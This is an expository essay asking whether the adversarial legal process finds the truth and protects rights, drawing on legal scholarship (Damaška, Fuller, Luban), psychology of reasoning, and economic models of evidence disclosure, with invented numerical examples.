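# The Adversarial Legal Process: Does It Find the Truth, and Does It Protect Rights?

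## What is the adversarial process, and how is it defended?

In an adversarial process, two opposed parties gather evidence, present it and argue from it, and a neutral decision-maker who took no part in the investigation decides between them. Courts in England, the United States and other common-law countries (those whose legal systems descend from England's) work this way in both civil and criminal cases. The textbook *Criminal Procedure and Punishment 2023* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission on Criminal Justice, which in 1993 described the English version as a system with "the judge as an umpire". The adversarial process is usually contrasted with the inquisitorial process of continental Europe, in which a judge or another official leads the inquiry and questions the witnesses.

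People use the phrase "adversarial process" loosely. The comparative lawyer Mirjan Damaška warns that it has no precise meaning, and distinguishes three senses in his encyclopedia entry *Adversary System*. *Our Adversary System* (1988), a Canadian law journal article, gives a serviceable list of four features. The proceedings are formal, with fixed rules on who may speak, when, and what counts as evidence. The presentation is partisan, with each side presenting what helps it. The fact-finder, whether judge or jury, is neutral and passive. The lawyers have professional duties, chiefly to pursue the client's interests and keep the client's secrets.

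The article treats those duties as part of the definition rather than a by-product of the other features, and with some reason. One alternative it reports, from the legal philosopher David Luban, is a court just like the American one, except that lawyers must point out evidence that favours the other side if the other side does not know of it. That court would still have a judge, a jury and two opposing tables, but its procedure would be very different.

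### One case through both procedures

Damaška (1975), in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, gives the example of a manslaughter charge after reckless driving. The court must find out how fast the car was going, what state the road was in, what the traffic signals showed and who was driving. It must also find out what the driver knew and intended. Damaška uses the case to sort facts into kinds and describes the two ways of taking evidence separately, but the same case can illustrate both if we add a witness, a pedestrian who saw the car.

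Under the inquisitorial process, one official builds a single case. That official is an investigating judge or, as in Germany, a prosecutor, who must look for evidence that clears the driver as well as evidence against him, according to a book synopsis from the bookseller Blackwell's. The defence may inspect the resulting file, which then goes to the trial court, so the judge has usually read a summary of what the pedestrian knows before she testifies. She is the court's witness rather than either side's, and a lawyer who rehearsed her evidence with her would come dangerously close to committing a criminal offence.

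At the trial the judge asks her to tell the story in her own words, and interrupts only to help her along or clarify a point. The judge then questions her, partly to test her credibility. The prosecution and defence question her last, picking up what Damaška calls the "informational crumbs". The proceeding becomes partisan only after all the evidence is in, when each side gives a one-sided summary. The defence speaks last, and the driver may add a statement.

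In an adversarial court, each side presents a case based on its own investigation. The prosecution calls the pedestrian because it expects her to help, and its lawyer may well have gone over her account with her beforehand. The lawyer asks her narrow questions that bring out the parts useful to the prosecution. The defence lawyer then cross-examines her, asking whether it was dark, whether she had been looking at her phone, and how she knows what fifty miles an hour looks like from the kerb. If the defence has found a mechanic who thinks the brakes failed, it calls him, and the prosecution cross-examines him.

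Jurors come to the trial having read nothing about the case. The judge may question witnesses and summon them, but *Our Adversary System* notes that judges rarely do, because lawyers see such intervention as at odds with their own role. Damaška adds that too much intervention can lead a higher court to reverse the judgment, and that a judge without a case file hardly knows what to ask.

The parties also decide what the trial covers. If they agree to leave out the state of the road, nobody inquires into it. A continental criminal court has to look into every relevant fact within the charge, whatever the parties prefer.

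Both accounts are simplified, and the 1975 picture of continental practice is now half a century old. Even then the two systems overlapped. Germany's 1877 code provided for cross-examination, though German courts did not use it, and in Spain and Scandinavia the parties did examine witnesses. The common-law trial has also changed a good deal. According to an unsigned companion entry to *Adversary System*, the judge in early English jury trials might act as inquisitor or even prosecutor, and the accused could not have counsel or call witnesses. More recent borrowing between the systems has led Souresh (2019), writing in *International Comparative Jurisprudence*, to call the contrast "increasingly less relevant".

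Both adversarial and inquisitorial systems have defence lawyers. *Conceptions of the Trial in Inquisitorial and Adversarial Procedure*, which compares France with England and Wales, describes a judge, a prosecutor and a defence in each, though their professional standing and jobs differ. Evidence that accused people do better with a lawyer therefore does not show that they do better when lawyers run the trial. Most cases in adversarial systems also never reach trial. In New York City in 1974, only 2% of felony arrests led to one, according to a newspaper report of the time cited in *Our Adversary System*. Most of the rest of the literature is still about trials.

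### Control and accuracy

Much of the difference between the two courtrooms is in who controls the evidence and argument that the decision-maker hears. A party's control over these is called process control, and control over the outcome is called decision control. In a contested adversarial trial, the driver has a great deal of process control through his lawyer, while the jury decides the verdict. In the inquisitorial trial, the judge has most of both kinds of control.

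German legal theorists once designed a model in which the judge could ask only the questions that the litigants suggested, which gave the parties more process control than they have in any common-law court. Damaška's entry recounts that many continental countries adopted features of this model for civil suits but refused to do so for criminal cases. They worried about cases like that of an insane defendant who, for tactical reasons, does not raise insanity. If the parties had full control, a passive court would have to convict him wrongly.

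A finding is "wrong" there if it is inaccurate, meaning that it doesn't match what happened. A finding about the car's speed is either true or false, and so is a finding about what the driver knew, though that is harder to establish. Whether his driving fell below the legal standard of care is a different kind of question, because the court has to apply a norm to the facts. Damaška argues that "true" can then only mean something like "correct within the law". So a claim that one procedure is better at finding the truth should be about facts like the speed. Accuracy is also separate from fairness and acceptance. A driver may feel that the court heard him out and accept its verdict even if it got the speed wrong by twenty miles an hour.

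### Two defences and two kinds of error

The truth rationale is the claim that findings are more accurate when opposing sides each present their own case than when the inquiry is neutral. The American jurist Lon Fuller supported it by pointing to the risk that an investigating judge makes up his mind too soon. The rights rationale is the claim that partisan representation protects a person's legal rights and dignity, whether or not it makes findings more accurate. Freedman's *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* (1998) is one of its main sources. *Our Adversary System* considers five other justifications, including that the lawyer is a kind of friend and that the trial works as a ritual, and concludes that none of the seven is convincing.

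Finding the truth and protecting rights can conflict, though defenders of the adversarial process tend to cite them together. Suppose the police search the driver's phone without the warrant that the law requires, and find a message with an undisputed time stamp that he typed seconds before the crash. If the court excludes the message, it upholds the driver's right and gives the police a reason to get a warrant next time, but its finding about the crash is less likely to be correct. The example reveals little about adversarial procedure itself, because several continental countries exclude illegally obtained evidence and some common-law countries do not. The privilege against self-incrimination creates the same difficulty, because the prosecution cannot force the driver to testify even though he knows the most about how he was driving.

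Damaška remarks in his entry that people often deny any tension between accurate results and high barriers to conviction. The tension is easier to deny if one counts only convictions of the innocent as mistakes. Courts also make mistakes when they acquit the guilty, and a rule that reduces wrongful convictions may increase wrongful acquittals by more.

In an invented example, 100 drivers stand trial, of whom 80 are guilty and 20 innocent. A court with moderate barriers convicts 76 of the guilty and 3 of the innocent, so it makes 4 wrongful acquittals and 3 wrongful convictions, or 7 errors in all. A court with high barriers convicts 60 of the guilty and 1 of the innocent, so it makes 20 wrongful acquittals and 1 wrongful conviction, or 21 errors. The second court has two thirds fewer wrongful convictions but three times as many errors in total.

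The second court may still be the better one. If one wrongful conviction is as bad as *w* wrongful acquittals, the first court's errors weigh 3*w* + 4 and the second's weigh *w* + 20, so the second does less harm whenever *w* is greater than 8. Anyone who takes literally the maxim that ten guilty people should escape rather than one innocent suffer will therefore choose the court with high barriers. Perhaps one should not take it so literally. Wasserman (1990), in *Should a Good Lawyer Do the Right Thing?*, thinks that such sayings express how much worse it is to convict the innocent than to acquit the guilty, without setting a ratio for trading one error against the other. Either way, the choice rests on a value other than truth, as Damaška insists. Even if the adversarial process convicts fewer innocent people, that does not show that it is more accurate.

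### What the defences are used to excuse

The contracts scholar Samuel Williston was once in court when a judge ruled in his client's favour. One of the judge's stated reasons was a supposed fact that a letter in front of Williston showed to be false. The other side's lawyers had never asked about the letter, and Williston kept quiet. He later admitted feeling "somewhat uncomfortable", but he had no doubt that he had behaved properly, since exposing the letter would have meant turning against his client. Williston tells the story in his autobiography, and Spaulding (2008) retells it in *The Rule of Law in Action*.

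Outside a courtroom most people would think badly of someone who let another person lose money over a mistake that he could have corrected by holding up a sheet of paper. The lawyer's reply is that the role requires it and the system requires the role. Luban (2007), in *The adversary system excuse*, examines this reply, and his earlier book *Lawyers and Justice* (1988) lays it out as a chain of four steps. Applied to Williston, it runs like this:

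1. The adversarial system is a good institution, because it finds the truth, or protects rights, or both.
2. The system cannot work without partisan lawyers, so their role is justified.
3. Nobody can fill that role without certain duties, such as loyalty and confidentiality, so the duties are justified.
4. Those duties required Williston to keep quiet about the letter, so his silence was justified.

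The whole justification depends on its first step, because it "is only as strong as its weakest link", as Wasserman puts it. If the adversarial process is no better than the alternatives at finding facts or protecting people, Williston can say only that the system exists and would be expensive to replace. Luban thinks this is roughly true of ordinary civil cases, and that such a weak justification "can excuse only slight moral wrongs". He allows criminal defense lawyers more leeway, because in their cases a lone individual faces the state.

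Wasserman doubts that even a strong first step is enough to justify the last. He takes up the Lake Pleasant case, in which a man charged with one murder told his lawyers about two other victims, teenagers whom the authorities still listed as missing. The lawyers photographed the bodies and told nobody, while the families went on hoping. Luban uses the chain to defend their silence, arguing that defence work depends on confidentiality. Wasserman answers that it depends on the general practice of keeping confidences, which would very likely have survived one discreet tip to the police. He grants that defence work might suffer badly if every lawyer made an exception whenever it seemed to do more good than harm, which is a reason to want a firm rule. But the excuse then needs a further argument that a lawyer should follow the rule even when breaking it would not damage the institution, and the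 four steps do not supply one.

Spaulding, who defends the lawyer's traditional role, criticizes Luban from the opposite direction. Luban writes in one place that the system excuses only slight wrongs, and in another that professional duty gives way to a "serious" moral obligation. This leaves unclear how serious the obligation must be and who decides. If lawyers must abandon their role over modest wrongs, clients will learn to keep them out of important decisions. But Luban's criticism doesn't reach most of what lawyers now do if only grave wrongs count. Lawyers also seldom know enough about a case to say how much harm they are doing. Williston's silence illustrates the problem. The false fact was only one of the reasons for the ruling, so the letter might or might not have changed the result, and Luban's standard gives a different answer in each case.

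## Why might partisan argument lead to the truth?

Anyone who excuses Williston's silence on the ground that the adversarial process finds the truth needs a reason to think that it does. The usual reason rests on four claims:

1. A party with something to win or lose searches harder for helpful evidence than a neutral official would, so two opposed parties turn up more between them.
2. Hearing two rival accounts keeps the decision-maker from settling too early on a familiar story.
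3. Each side has a motive to find the other side's mistakes and lies, and cross-examination gives it the means.
4. A neutral listener who has heard both cases at full strength can tell which is closer to the truth.

If all four hold, a court that listens to partisans should make more accurate findings than one that runs its own inquiry. All four are empirical claims, since none of them is true by definition of "adversarial". They are also comparative, so partisans must, for example, search better than a German prosecutor, who is required to look for evidence on both sides.

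### Settling too early

The claim about early judgment comes mostly from Lon Fuller, who taught law at Harvard. He made it in the essay *The Adversary System* and, with the lawyer John Randall, in a 1958 report for a joint conference of American practising and academic lawyers. A judge who leads an inquiry has to start with some idea of what happened, or he won't know what to ask. Suppose the file on the reckless driver mentions a young man, a Saturday night and a receipt from a bar. The judge has seen many such cases, so his working theory is that the driver was drunk.

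Fuller and Randall think that a judge becomes committed to a working theory of this kind without noticing. Evidence that fits the theory makes a strong impression on him, while he pays less attention to evidence that doesn't. The file may also contain a record of a failed brake inspection, but he treats it as a minor detail. Two lawyers arguing for different interpretations keep the question open long enough that he has to look at the particulars.

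Fuller treats the fault as a natural human tendency to judge "too swiftly in terms of the familiar" before knowing all the facts. Researchers who later tested his claim called this tendency bias, by which they meant something much narrower than favouritism. An honest judge who rather likes the driver can be biased in this way, and long experience may make him more prone to it, because more cases will look familiar to him.

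Damaška accepts much of this. He adds that an early theory influences the questions a judge asks as well as what the judge believes, so an answer that would have contradicted the theory may never come out. Judges usually know about the danger, which reduces it somewhat. Some continental lawyers who know the Anglo-American system even call the questioning judge's position "psychologically unbearable". But Damaška, writing in 1975, notes that even experimental psychologists were relying largely on intuition on this question.

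The argument has a gap, because early judgments can be right. Stories become familiar because they happen often, so a judge who guesses "drunk driver" from that file may well be correct. Keeping the question open improves accuracy only if it corrects wrong first guesses more often than it overturns right ones. Jurors can also settle early, because they hear the prosecution's witnesses, sometimes for days, before the defence calls anyone. If they fix on the prosecution's story as readily as an investigating judge fixes on his own, Fuller's claim fails. In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker tested a version of his claim in the laboratory.

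Fuller and Randall also argue from the limits of what one person can do. A judge without advocates has to build the strongest case for the prosecution and then the strongest case for the defence, sympathizing fully with each as he builds it. Then he must become neutral again and distrust the arguments he has just thought of. When lawyers build the two cases, the judge only has to assess them neutrally.

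The two men think an advocate who wants to win so much that he will "muddy the headwaters of decision" does his job badly. Their argument therefore applies only to lawyers who make a case clearer, and it leaves open how many lawyers do. Fuller also valued advocacy for a reason that has little to do with accuracy. In a passage that Freedman quotes, he says that advocacy keeps "sound and wholesome" the procedure by which a society condemns one of its members, which it could do even in a trial that got the speed of the car wrong.

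### Finding evidence and exposing mistakes

Partisan lawyers can improve the evidence in cases other than their own. Freedman retells examples from the law professor John Mitchell. In one community, defence lawyers in drug cases argued that the prosecution had only one police officer's word. After four acquittals, the police began to back up their drug buys with hidden transmitters and marked money. In other cases, juries acquitted because investigators had not dusted for fingerprints. Later, a robbery suspect never went to trial because the prints on the cash drawer were not his.

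The robbery case supports the truth rationale, since the prints may well have saved an innocent man. But the police found the new evidence, under pressure from people who had only pointed out that it was missing. A continental judge who refused to convict on one officer's word would presumably have put the same pressure on them. We also don't know how many of the four people acquitted in the drug cases were guilty, so we can't tell from these examples whether verdicts became more accurate overall.

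A party that searches hard may also keep what it finds to itself. Damaška thinks that the court probably gets somewhat more information under the inquisitorial process. Official investigators normally pass on everything they find, whereas adversaries are often reluctant to share, and common-law rules of evidence exclude much relevant evidence. He concedes that the larger body of information may be less reliable. This is only his estimate, but it shows that a fair test would have to count the evidence that reaches the decision-maker. The claim about searching would be weakened if neutral investigators with the same time and money put as many relevant facts before the court. Economists have worked out conditions under which competition between the parties forces them to reveal the facts.

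A party may have a strong motive to look for evidence but lack the money to do it. For example, a driver may want evidence about the brakes more than anyone else in the courtroom but not get it because they can't pay a mechanic to examine them.

Damaška is less sure than many common-law lawyers would be that partisan questioning exposes mistakes. He thinks a hostile questioner may be better placed to show that the pedestrian saw badly or has filled a gap in her memory, but says the psychology of witnesses makes this much less certain than the advantage of suspended judgment. He also quotes the American judge Marvin Frankel, who called cross-examination "equally lethal for heroes and villains". It can make a reliable witness look unreliable even when the lawyer means well.

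An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose that 100 pedestrians testify about the speed of a car, of whom 80 are accurate and 20 are mistaken, and that a skilled cross-examiner can rattle 60% of the mistaken ones and 50% of the accurate ones. Then 12 mistaken and 40 accurate witnesses will look shaky on the stand. Since 77% of the shaky witnesses are accurate, a juror who disbelieves one will usually be wrong to do so. If the cross-examiner rattled only 5% of the accurate witnesses, only 4 of the 16 shaky witnesses would be accurate, and the juror would usually be right. So examples of liars who broke down on the stand are not enough to establish that cross-examination exposes error. We also need to know how often truthful witnesses break down.

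### Why hearing both sides might help

The belief that a listener can judge well between two full cases has a respectable history outside the law. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person who knows only his own side of a question knows little even of that. He has to hear the objections from people who believe them and "do their very utmost for them", not just from teachers who reject them. The same problem arises for an investigating judge who thinks the driver guilty, even if he works dutifully through the points in the driver's favour.

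Mill thought that debate often made the debaters more stubborn, and that the benefit went to "the calmer and more disinterested bystander". He also thought that very few people can judge fairly between two sides when only one of them has an advocate. The jury comes about as close to supplying such bystanders as any institution is likely to.

Lawyers fit Mill's argument less well, because he wanted to hear from people who believe what they argue, and a defence lawyer may privately think the client is guilty. This may not matter if what helps the listener is the advocate's effort, which a fee can buy. But in ordinary debate, when informed people sincerely defend a view, that is some evidence that the view has some merit. In a contested trial, someone defends the accused however strong the evidence is, so jurors learn nothing from the existence of a defence.

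The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offer a psychological account that would explain why Mill's bystander needs two speakers. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), they argue that human reasoning evolved mainly for persuading other people and for judging whether to be persuaded. When people produce arguments, they look for reasons that support their own side and are easily satisfied with them. They are much more demanding when they assess somebody else's arguments, especially ones they disagree with.

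This tendency is a serious defect in a person thinking alone, since he piles up reasons for his first guess and nobody objects. In a discussion it becomes a useful division of labour, because each person can concentrate on his own side while the others look for what is wrong with it. Fuller's investigating judge reasons alone, so he has nobody to challenge his first guess.

Mercier and Sperber draw on experiments with the selection task, a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. In a standard version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether it is true that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Many choose the E, or the E and the 4. The right answer is the E and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing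 behind the 4 could.

David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998), in *Collaborative Reasoning*, gave the selection task to 143 American undergraduates, who worked either alone or in groups of five or six that discussed the problem. Nine percent of the 32 individuals chose the right cards, compared with 75% of the 20 groups.

This large difference could have come about in two ways. Groups may have worked out an answer that none of their members had at the start, or one member may have known it and convinced the rest. If 9% of people can solve the puzzle alone, about 40% of groups of that size should contain a solver by chance, so 75% suggests that the groups did more than adopt their best member's answer. But the 9% is only three people. If the true rate were 20%, around 70% of groups would contain a solver, and the result would be much less surprising. Moshman and Geil credit joint reasoning, not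 imitation or peer pressure. In either case, students who had been wrong recognized a better argument when they heard one, as a defender of the trial needs jurors to do.

### Is a trial like a discussion group?

A student who has argued for turning over the 4 can drop the idea as soon as someone explains the 7, but a defence lawyer who becomes convinced halfway through the trial that the driver was doing seventy can't announce it. Any change of mind has to happen among the jurors, who are much more like the students than the lawyers are when they retire to discuss the case. The experiment may therefore be better evidence for group deliberation by decision-makers than for partisan presentation of evidence, and panels of judges in continental courts deliberate too.

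The undergraduates also had all the cards in front of them, whereas in a trial each side holds some of the evidence and has reasons to coach witnesses and conceal what hurts it. A juror may judge the arguments she hears very well and still go wrong because of a document she never saw. Members of a discussion group can also ask questions, but Damaška points out that a passive decision-maker may badly want to ask a witness something at a crucial moment and be unable to.

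Jurors also can't check an answer the way people solving the Wason selection task can. Once someone explains why the 7 card matters, the others can check the reasoning for themselves, but nobody in a jury room can check how fast the car was going. Mercier and Sperber expect argument to work well when people disagree but share an interest in finding the right answer. Jurors mostly share that interest and the prosecution ought to, but a guilty driver does not.

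People sometimes defend the trial by comparing it with science, where rival camps attack each other's theories and the better theory tends to survive, but the success of science is weak evidence for the way a trial divides up an inquiry. Scientists can be partisan, but they may abandon a theory or propose a third one, and their critics can repeat the measurement. A sensible health ministry would not test a drug by hiring one team to prove that it works and another to prove that it doesn't, and then letting each team hide its failed trials. The comparison still has some merit, since a court has to reconstruct a single past event from the accounts of people who may be lying, a problem that chemists rarely have.

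A courtroom is better than Mill's public debate in one respect, which is that the judge has to listen. Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, notes that a campaigner can't be sure anyone will listen to his arguments. We don't condemn a voter who falls asleep in front of the television as we would condemn a judge who sleeps through the lawyers' speeches. The parties to a case are guaranteed a chance to present proofs and reasoned arguments, and the decision then has to be rationally defensible in a way that an election result does not.

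Fuller also explains where partisan argument stops working. A woman named Timken left a collection of paintings to two museums "in equal shares" without saying which museum should get which paintings. Whether a museum wants the Cézanne depends on whether it is getting the Renoir, so the museums have no clear issue on which to argue opposing cases. Fuller calls such problems polycentric, or many-centred, and thinks most disputes have a polycentric element.

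His less obvious example is an injured person who sues a railway for not building an underpass at a crossing. The crossing may be no different from the others on the line, and building underpasses at all of them might kill more people, through blasting accidents and the like, than it would save. A suit between one person and the railway cannot bring all of that before the court, so the court may hear both sides in full and still not learn everything that matters.

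### Opposition without hired partisans

Even if all four claims are true, many of the practices they support do not require lawyers who are paid to win. Luban has sketched a panel of three judges, two of whom investigate and present the case from the two parties' points of view but must also point out the strengths and weaknesses of both. He has also sketched a system in which one judge investigates and hands a file to a separate fact-finder. Separating the two jobs partly addresses Fuller's worry, because the person who formed the early theory no longer decides the case, although the theory may have influenced what went into the file.

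The panel would keep the two opposed presentations and remove most of the reason to hide things. It would also remove the partisan's motive to win, since a judge who looks at the case from the driver's side loses nothing if the driver goes to prison. So the argument for using hired partisans rather than such a panel depends heavily on whether people who stand to win or lose search harder for evidence and for the other side's mistakes, by enough to make up for whatever they keep from the court.

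## When does competition between interested parties reveal the facts?

Economists have modeled the trade-off between searching hard for evidence and disclosing it. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik 2009) presents it in its simplest form, with a decision-maker who relies on a single adviser. The adviser wants the same outcome as she does but starts with a different opinion about the facts. The further apart their opinions are, the harder he looks for evidence and the less of it he discloses.

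An adversarial court hears two opposing parties, so one may disclose what the other hides. Whether that is enough to reveal the facts depends on what each party can hide, fake or afford, and the models are based on different assumptions about this.

### Evidence that nobody can fake

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, assume that a party can withhold evidence but can't forge it. As an invented example, suppose the reckless driver's car has a speed recorder, and everyone knows that he has the reading. The reading is equally likely to be 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles an hour, and he wants the court's estimate of his speed to be as low as possible.

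1. If the court ignores his silence, it guesses the average, 55. A driver whose reading is 40 or 50 does better by producing it.
2. A court that realizes this knows that a silent driver was doing 60 or 70, so it guesses 65.
3. A driver whose reading is 60 now does better by producing it too.
4. That leaves only 70, so the court takes silence to mean 70 and the driver gains nothing by hiding the reading.

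The court learns the speed every time from one self-interested party, without an opponent. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and what the parties want. This poses a difficulty for the truth rationale for adversarial process, because an investigating judge can also be suspicious of silence.

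Competition matters more when the court is naive. A juror who stops at the first step guesses 55 whenever the driver is silent, so drivers with readings of 60 and 70 keep quiet. But a prosecution that also has the reading will produce it in exactly those cases. Any reading above or below the juror's guess helps one side, and that side produces it. Milgrom and Roberts find that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, the decision-maker can need less prior knowledge and strategic sophistication, or even none. Without that opposition, a naive court can go wrong however many parties it hears. For example, two manufacturers who blame each other for a crash may both prefer to keep quiet about a defect their products share.

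Now suppose that half of all cars have no working recorder, and the court can't tell which. A driver with a bad reading can stay silent and look like a driver who has no reading. The court's best guess about a silent driver is then about 58, so drivers with readings of 60 and 70 stay silent. The court guesses 58 for a driver who was doing 70, and also for an unlucky driver who was doing 40 with a broken recorder. The prosecution can correct the first mistake only if it can get the reading itself. The law may also forbid treating silence as suspicious. American jurors, for example, may not hold a defendant's refusal to testify against him. Block, Parker and Dusek (1998), in *Fact-Finding in the Legal Procedure*, used laboratory experiments to study the question of who knows what.

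Cross-examination lets a lawyer ask a witness what she has left out, but it doesn't necessarily reduce errors. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models a plaintiff who may have one piece of evidence or two and can leave out the damaging one. The defendant's lawyer tries to make the plaintiff look as though he is hiding something, and sometimes succeeds even when the plaintiff is honest. If the questioning stops there, it doesn't reduce errors, but turns some mistakes in the plaintiff's favour into mistakes in the defendant's favour.

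The cross-examining lawyer wants the plaintiff to fail as often as possible while the court still takes failure seriously, whether or not the plaintiff is honest. After a failure, the court is therefore about equally likely to be wrong whichever way it decides. A plaintiff who expects this treatment also spends less on investigation, so the court is worse informed than it would be without cross-examination.

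The result improves if the plaintiff's own lawyer can ask further questions after cross-examination (redirect examination). For any given body of evidence, the court then makes fewer errors than it would without cross-examination. But the plaintiff still has less reason to investigate, so the overall effect on accuracy could be positive or negative.

### Why two partisans might beat one neutral investigator

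A fair comparison should give the neutral investigator a decent chance of finding the facts. Shin (1996), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, assumes that the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties, and still finds the adversarial procedure strictly superior. He attributes its advantage to increasing returns, meaning that each further improvement in a party's information helps the arbitrator more than the last, which is not true of improvements in the arbitrator's own information.

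A toy example, simpler than Shin's model, shows how this can happen. Suppose the brakes failed in 50 of 100 crashes. The driver can find out what happened to the brakes in 90% of cases, because it is his car, and the prosecution can in 50%. Each side presents proof only when it helps its own case. The driver therefore proves brake failure in 45 cases, and the prosecution proves that the brakes worked in 25. Both sides are silent in the other 30, and the brakes failed in 5 of those. A court that knows the driver has better access will decide all 30 against him and make 5 mistakes. An inquisitor who can find the truth in 70% of cases, the average of the two parties, has to guess in the remaining 30 and gets about 15 wrong.

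The court does better because it learns from the driver's silence as well as from his evidence. It would make 25 mistakes if he could find the truth in only 50% of cases, like the prosecution. It would make just as many if he could find it in only 10%, because it would then rely on the prosecution's silence instead. So raising his success rate from 10% to 50% prevents no mistakes, while raising it from 50% to 90% prevents 20. For the inquisitor, each of those improvements would prevent 20.

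In this example, the advantage depends on how often each party can find the truth and on whether the court knows which party has the better access. If both parties could find the truth in 70% of cases, the two procedures would do equally well. If the court wrongly believed that the prosecution had the better access, it would decide the 30 silent cases for the driver and make 25 mistakes, more than the inquisitor would make.

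In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) give a different reason for using partisans: they cost less. In their model, nobody can observe how hard an investigator works, so his pay can depend only on the decision. If a neutral investigator finds strong evidence on both sides, the evidence cancels out and the decision is the same as if he had found nothing. Nobody can then reward him for that work without also rewarding him for idleness.

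Suppose, for illustration, that searching for evidence on one side costs $1,000 of effort and succeeds a quarter of the time. A neutral investigator gets a bonus when the evidence points only one way. If he searches on one side, he has a 25% chance of the bonus, and if he searches on both, he has a 37.5% chance. The second search adds only 12.5 percentage points, so the bonus has to be $8,000 to cover its cost, and his average pay is $3,000.

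Two advocates each search for evidence on one side, and each gets a bonus if he finds something and his opponent doesn't, which happens 18.75% of the time. A bonus of about $5,333 is enough to persuade each to search, so each earns $1,000 on average and the two together cost $2,000. If searches succeeded half the time, a second search would not raise the neutral investigator's chance of a bonus, so no bonus would persuade him to search on both sides. He would also be tempted, if he found evidence for both sides, to hide the evidence for one of them.

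All this assumes that pay depends on the decision. But a German prosecutor draws a salary whatever the court decides, and a supervisor can check whether he interviewed the mechanic. *Partisan Advocates*, an article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the argument to contracts that pay for information instead of results, and finds that partisans still cost less than impartial agents. Lower cost does not by itself improve accuracy, though the money saved could pay for more searching.

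### A court that sees only the extremes

Interested parties may gather evidence cheaply but show the court an unrepresentative selection of it. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weigh the parties' better information against the neutrality of an ideal inquisitor and find that neither system always does better. Their adversarial court bases its estimate on the difference between the most favourable evidence that each party produces, while their inquisitorial court uses the average of all the evidence it finds.

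The table below uses the simplest version, in which the adversarial court splits the difference. Each item of evidence is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the truth is the mean, 0.5. The plaintiff wants a high finding and shows only his highest item, while the defendant shows only her lowest. On average, the highest of *n* items is *n*/(*n* + 1) and the lowest is 1/(*n* + 1). The last two columns give each court's typical (root-mean-square) error if the neutral investigator draws as many items as the two parties together.

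| Items drawn by plaintiff and defendant | Expected highest | Expected lowest | Midpoint | Error of adversarial court | Error of neutral court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.50 | 0.059 | 0.065 |
| 20 and 5 | 0.952 | 0.167 | 0.56 | 0.095 | 0.058 |

When the parties search equally, the partisan court is slightly more accurate, even though it sees only two of twenty items of evidence. When the plaintiff can afford four times as many items, he moves the finding from 0.50 to 0.56. This is worth about $6,000 to him on a $100,000 claim, even though none of his evidence is false. AI advocates of unequal skill could tilt a finding in the same way.

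A judge who knew how many pieces of evidence each side had examined could correct for any imbalance. But a plaintiff who consulted twenty experts and called only one to testify has no reason to mention the other nineteen.

Even with equal resources, the partisan court may not do well. The extremes are informative here because the evidence has sharp limits at 0 and 1. If the evidence followed a bell curve, with occasional outliers, splitting the difference between two sets of ten would produce nearly twice the error of averaging all twenty.

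When each party can show more than one item of evidence, the amount they show can also be informative. *Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001) describes an earlier model by Froeb and Kobayashi in which each party pays to flip the same coin and reports only favourable results, which are heads for the plaintiff and tails for the defendant. The jury naively treats these reports as a random sample. If the coin lands heads 80% of the time, the plaintiff needs 1.25 flips on average to get a head, while the defendant needs five to get a tail. Favourable evidence costs the plaintiff a quarter as much, so he produces four times as much of it, and the jury correctly estimates the chance of heads at 80%. In Froeb and Kobayashi's numerical example, this worked even when the jury started out biased.

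Froeb and Kobayashi modelled a jury's bias as something added to the evidence. Farmer and Pecorino instead had the bias multiply the evidence, and found that competing evidence no longer cancelled the bias and in some circumstances made it worse. So whether partisan evidence corrects a prejudiced jury depends on how the prejudice works, which is a question for psychologists.

A court can also go wrong when it has all the evidence. In *Adversarial Decision-Making*, Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016) assume that both sides have the same facts and offer the court rival interpretations, as economists do when they predict prices after a merger. If the court can always tell which interpretation fits the facts better, neither side exaggerates, because it would lose to a slightly more honest opponent, and so both propose the best interpretation.

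If the court sometimes picks the worse interpretation of the evidence, exaggeration becomes a reasonable gamble. Decisions then lean towards the side with the less likely and more extreme interpretation. This bias disappears as the court gets better at comparing interpretations or as more evidence becomes available. Parties often hire experts because the judge can't assess the subject herself, so the bias should be worst where courts rely on experts most.

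### Evidence that people can fake

In *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (2011), Emons and Fluet drop the assumption that parties can't forge evidence. They model a dispute over damages in which both parties know the true amount, *x*. Testifying has a fixed cost, γ, and a party who claims *y* instead of *x* pays a further κ(*y* − *x*)². Big lies are therefore disproportionately expensive, as when an expert charges more the further he has to stretch the truth. In this model, an "inquisitorial" arbiter decides whether to hear neither party, one or both, but doesn't investigate for himself.

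Suppose the court expects damages of $100,000 before hearing anyone, testifying costs $2,000, and κ is 0.025 when amounts are in thousands of dollars. In the adversarial procedure, nobody testifies if the true figure is between $98,000 and $102,000, because the possible gain doesn't cover the cost. If the true figure is $130,000, only the plaintiff testifies. He claims about $148,000, and the court awards $130,000 because it knows how much exaggeration to expect, so a plaintiff who honestly claimed $130,000 would get less than he deserved.

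An inquisitorial arbiter can make both parties testify. Each then has half as much influence on the award as a party heard alone, and exaggerates half as much. The plaintiff claims $140,000, the defendant claims $120,000, and the arbiter takes the average. Hearing both parties costs a total of $9,000, compared with $12,000 for hearing one, because the parties spend less on distorting the evidence.

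Emons and Fluet compare adversarial and inquisitorial procedures by adding the harm from inaccurate awards to the cost of testimony. When distortion isn't too expensive overall, the adversarial procedure does better if accuracy is moderately important, and the inquisitorial one does better if accuracy matters very little or a great deal. The inquisitorial procedure does better when accuracy matters a great deal because the arbiter can order testimony in close cases where the parties would have kept quiet. It does better however much accuracy matters if the parties would spend heavily on distortion, testifying costs little, and the court has little idea of the damages beforehand.

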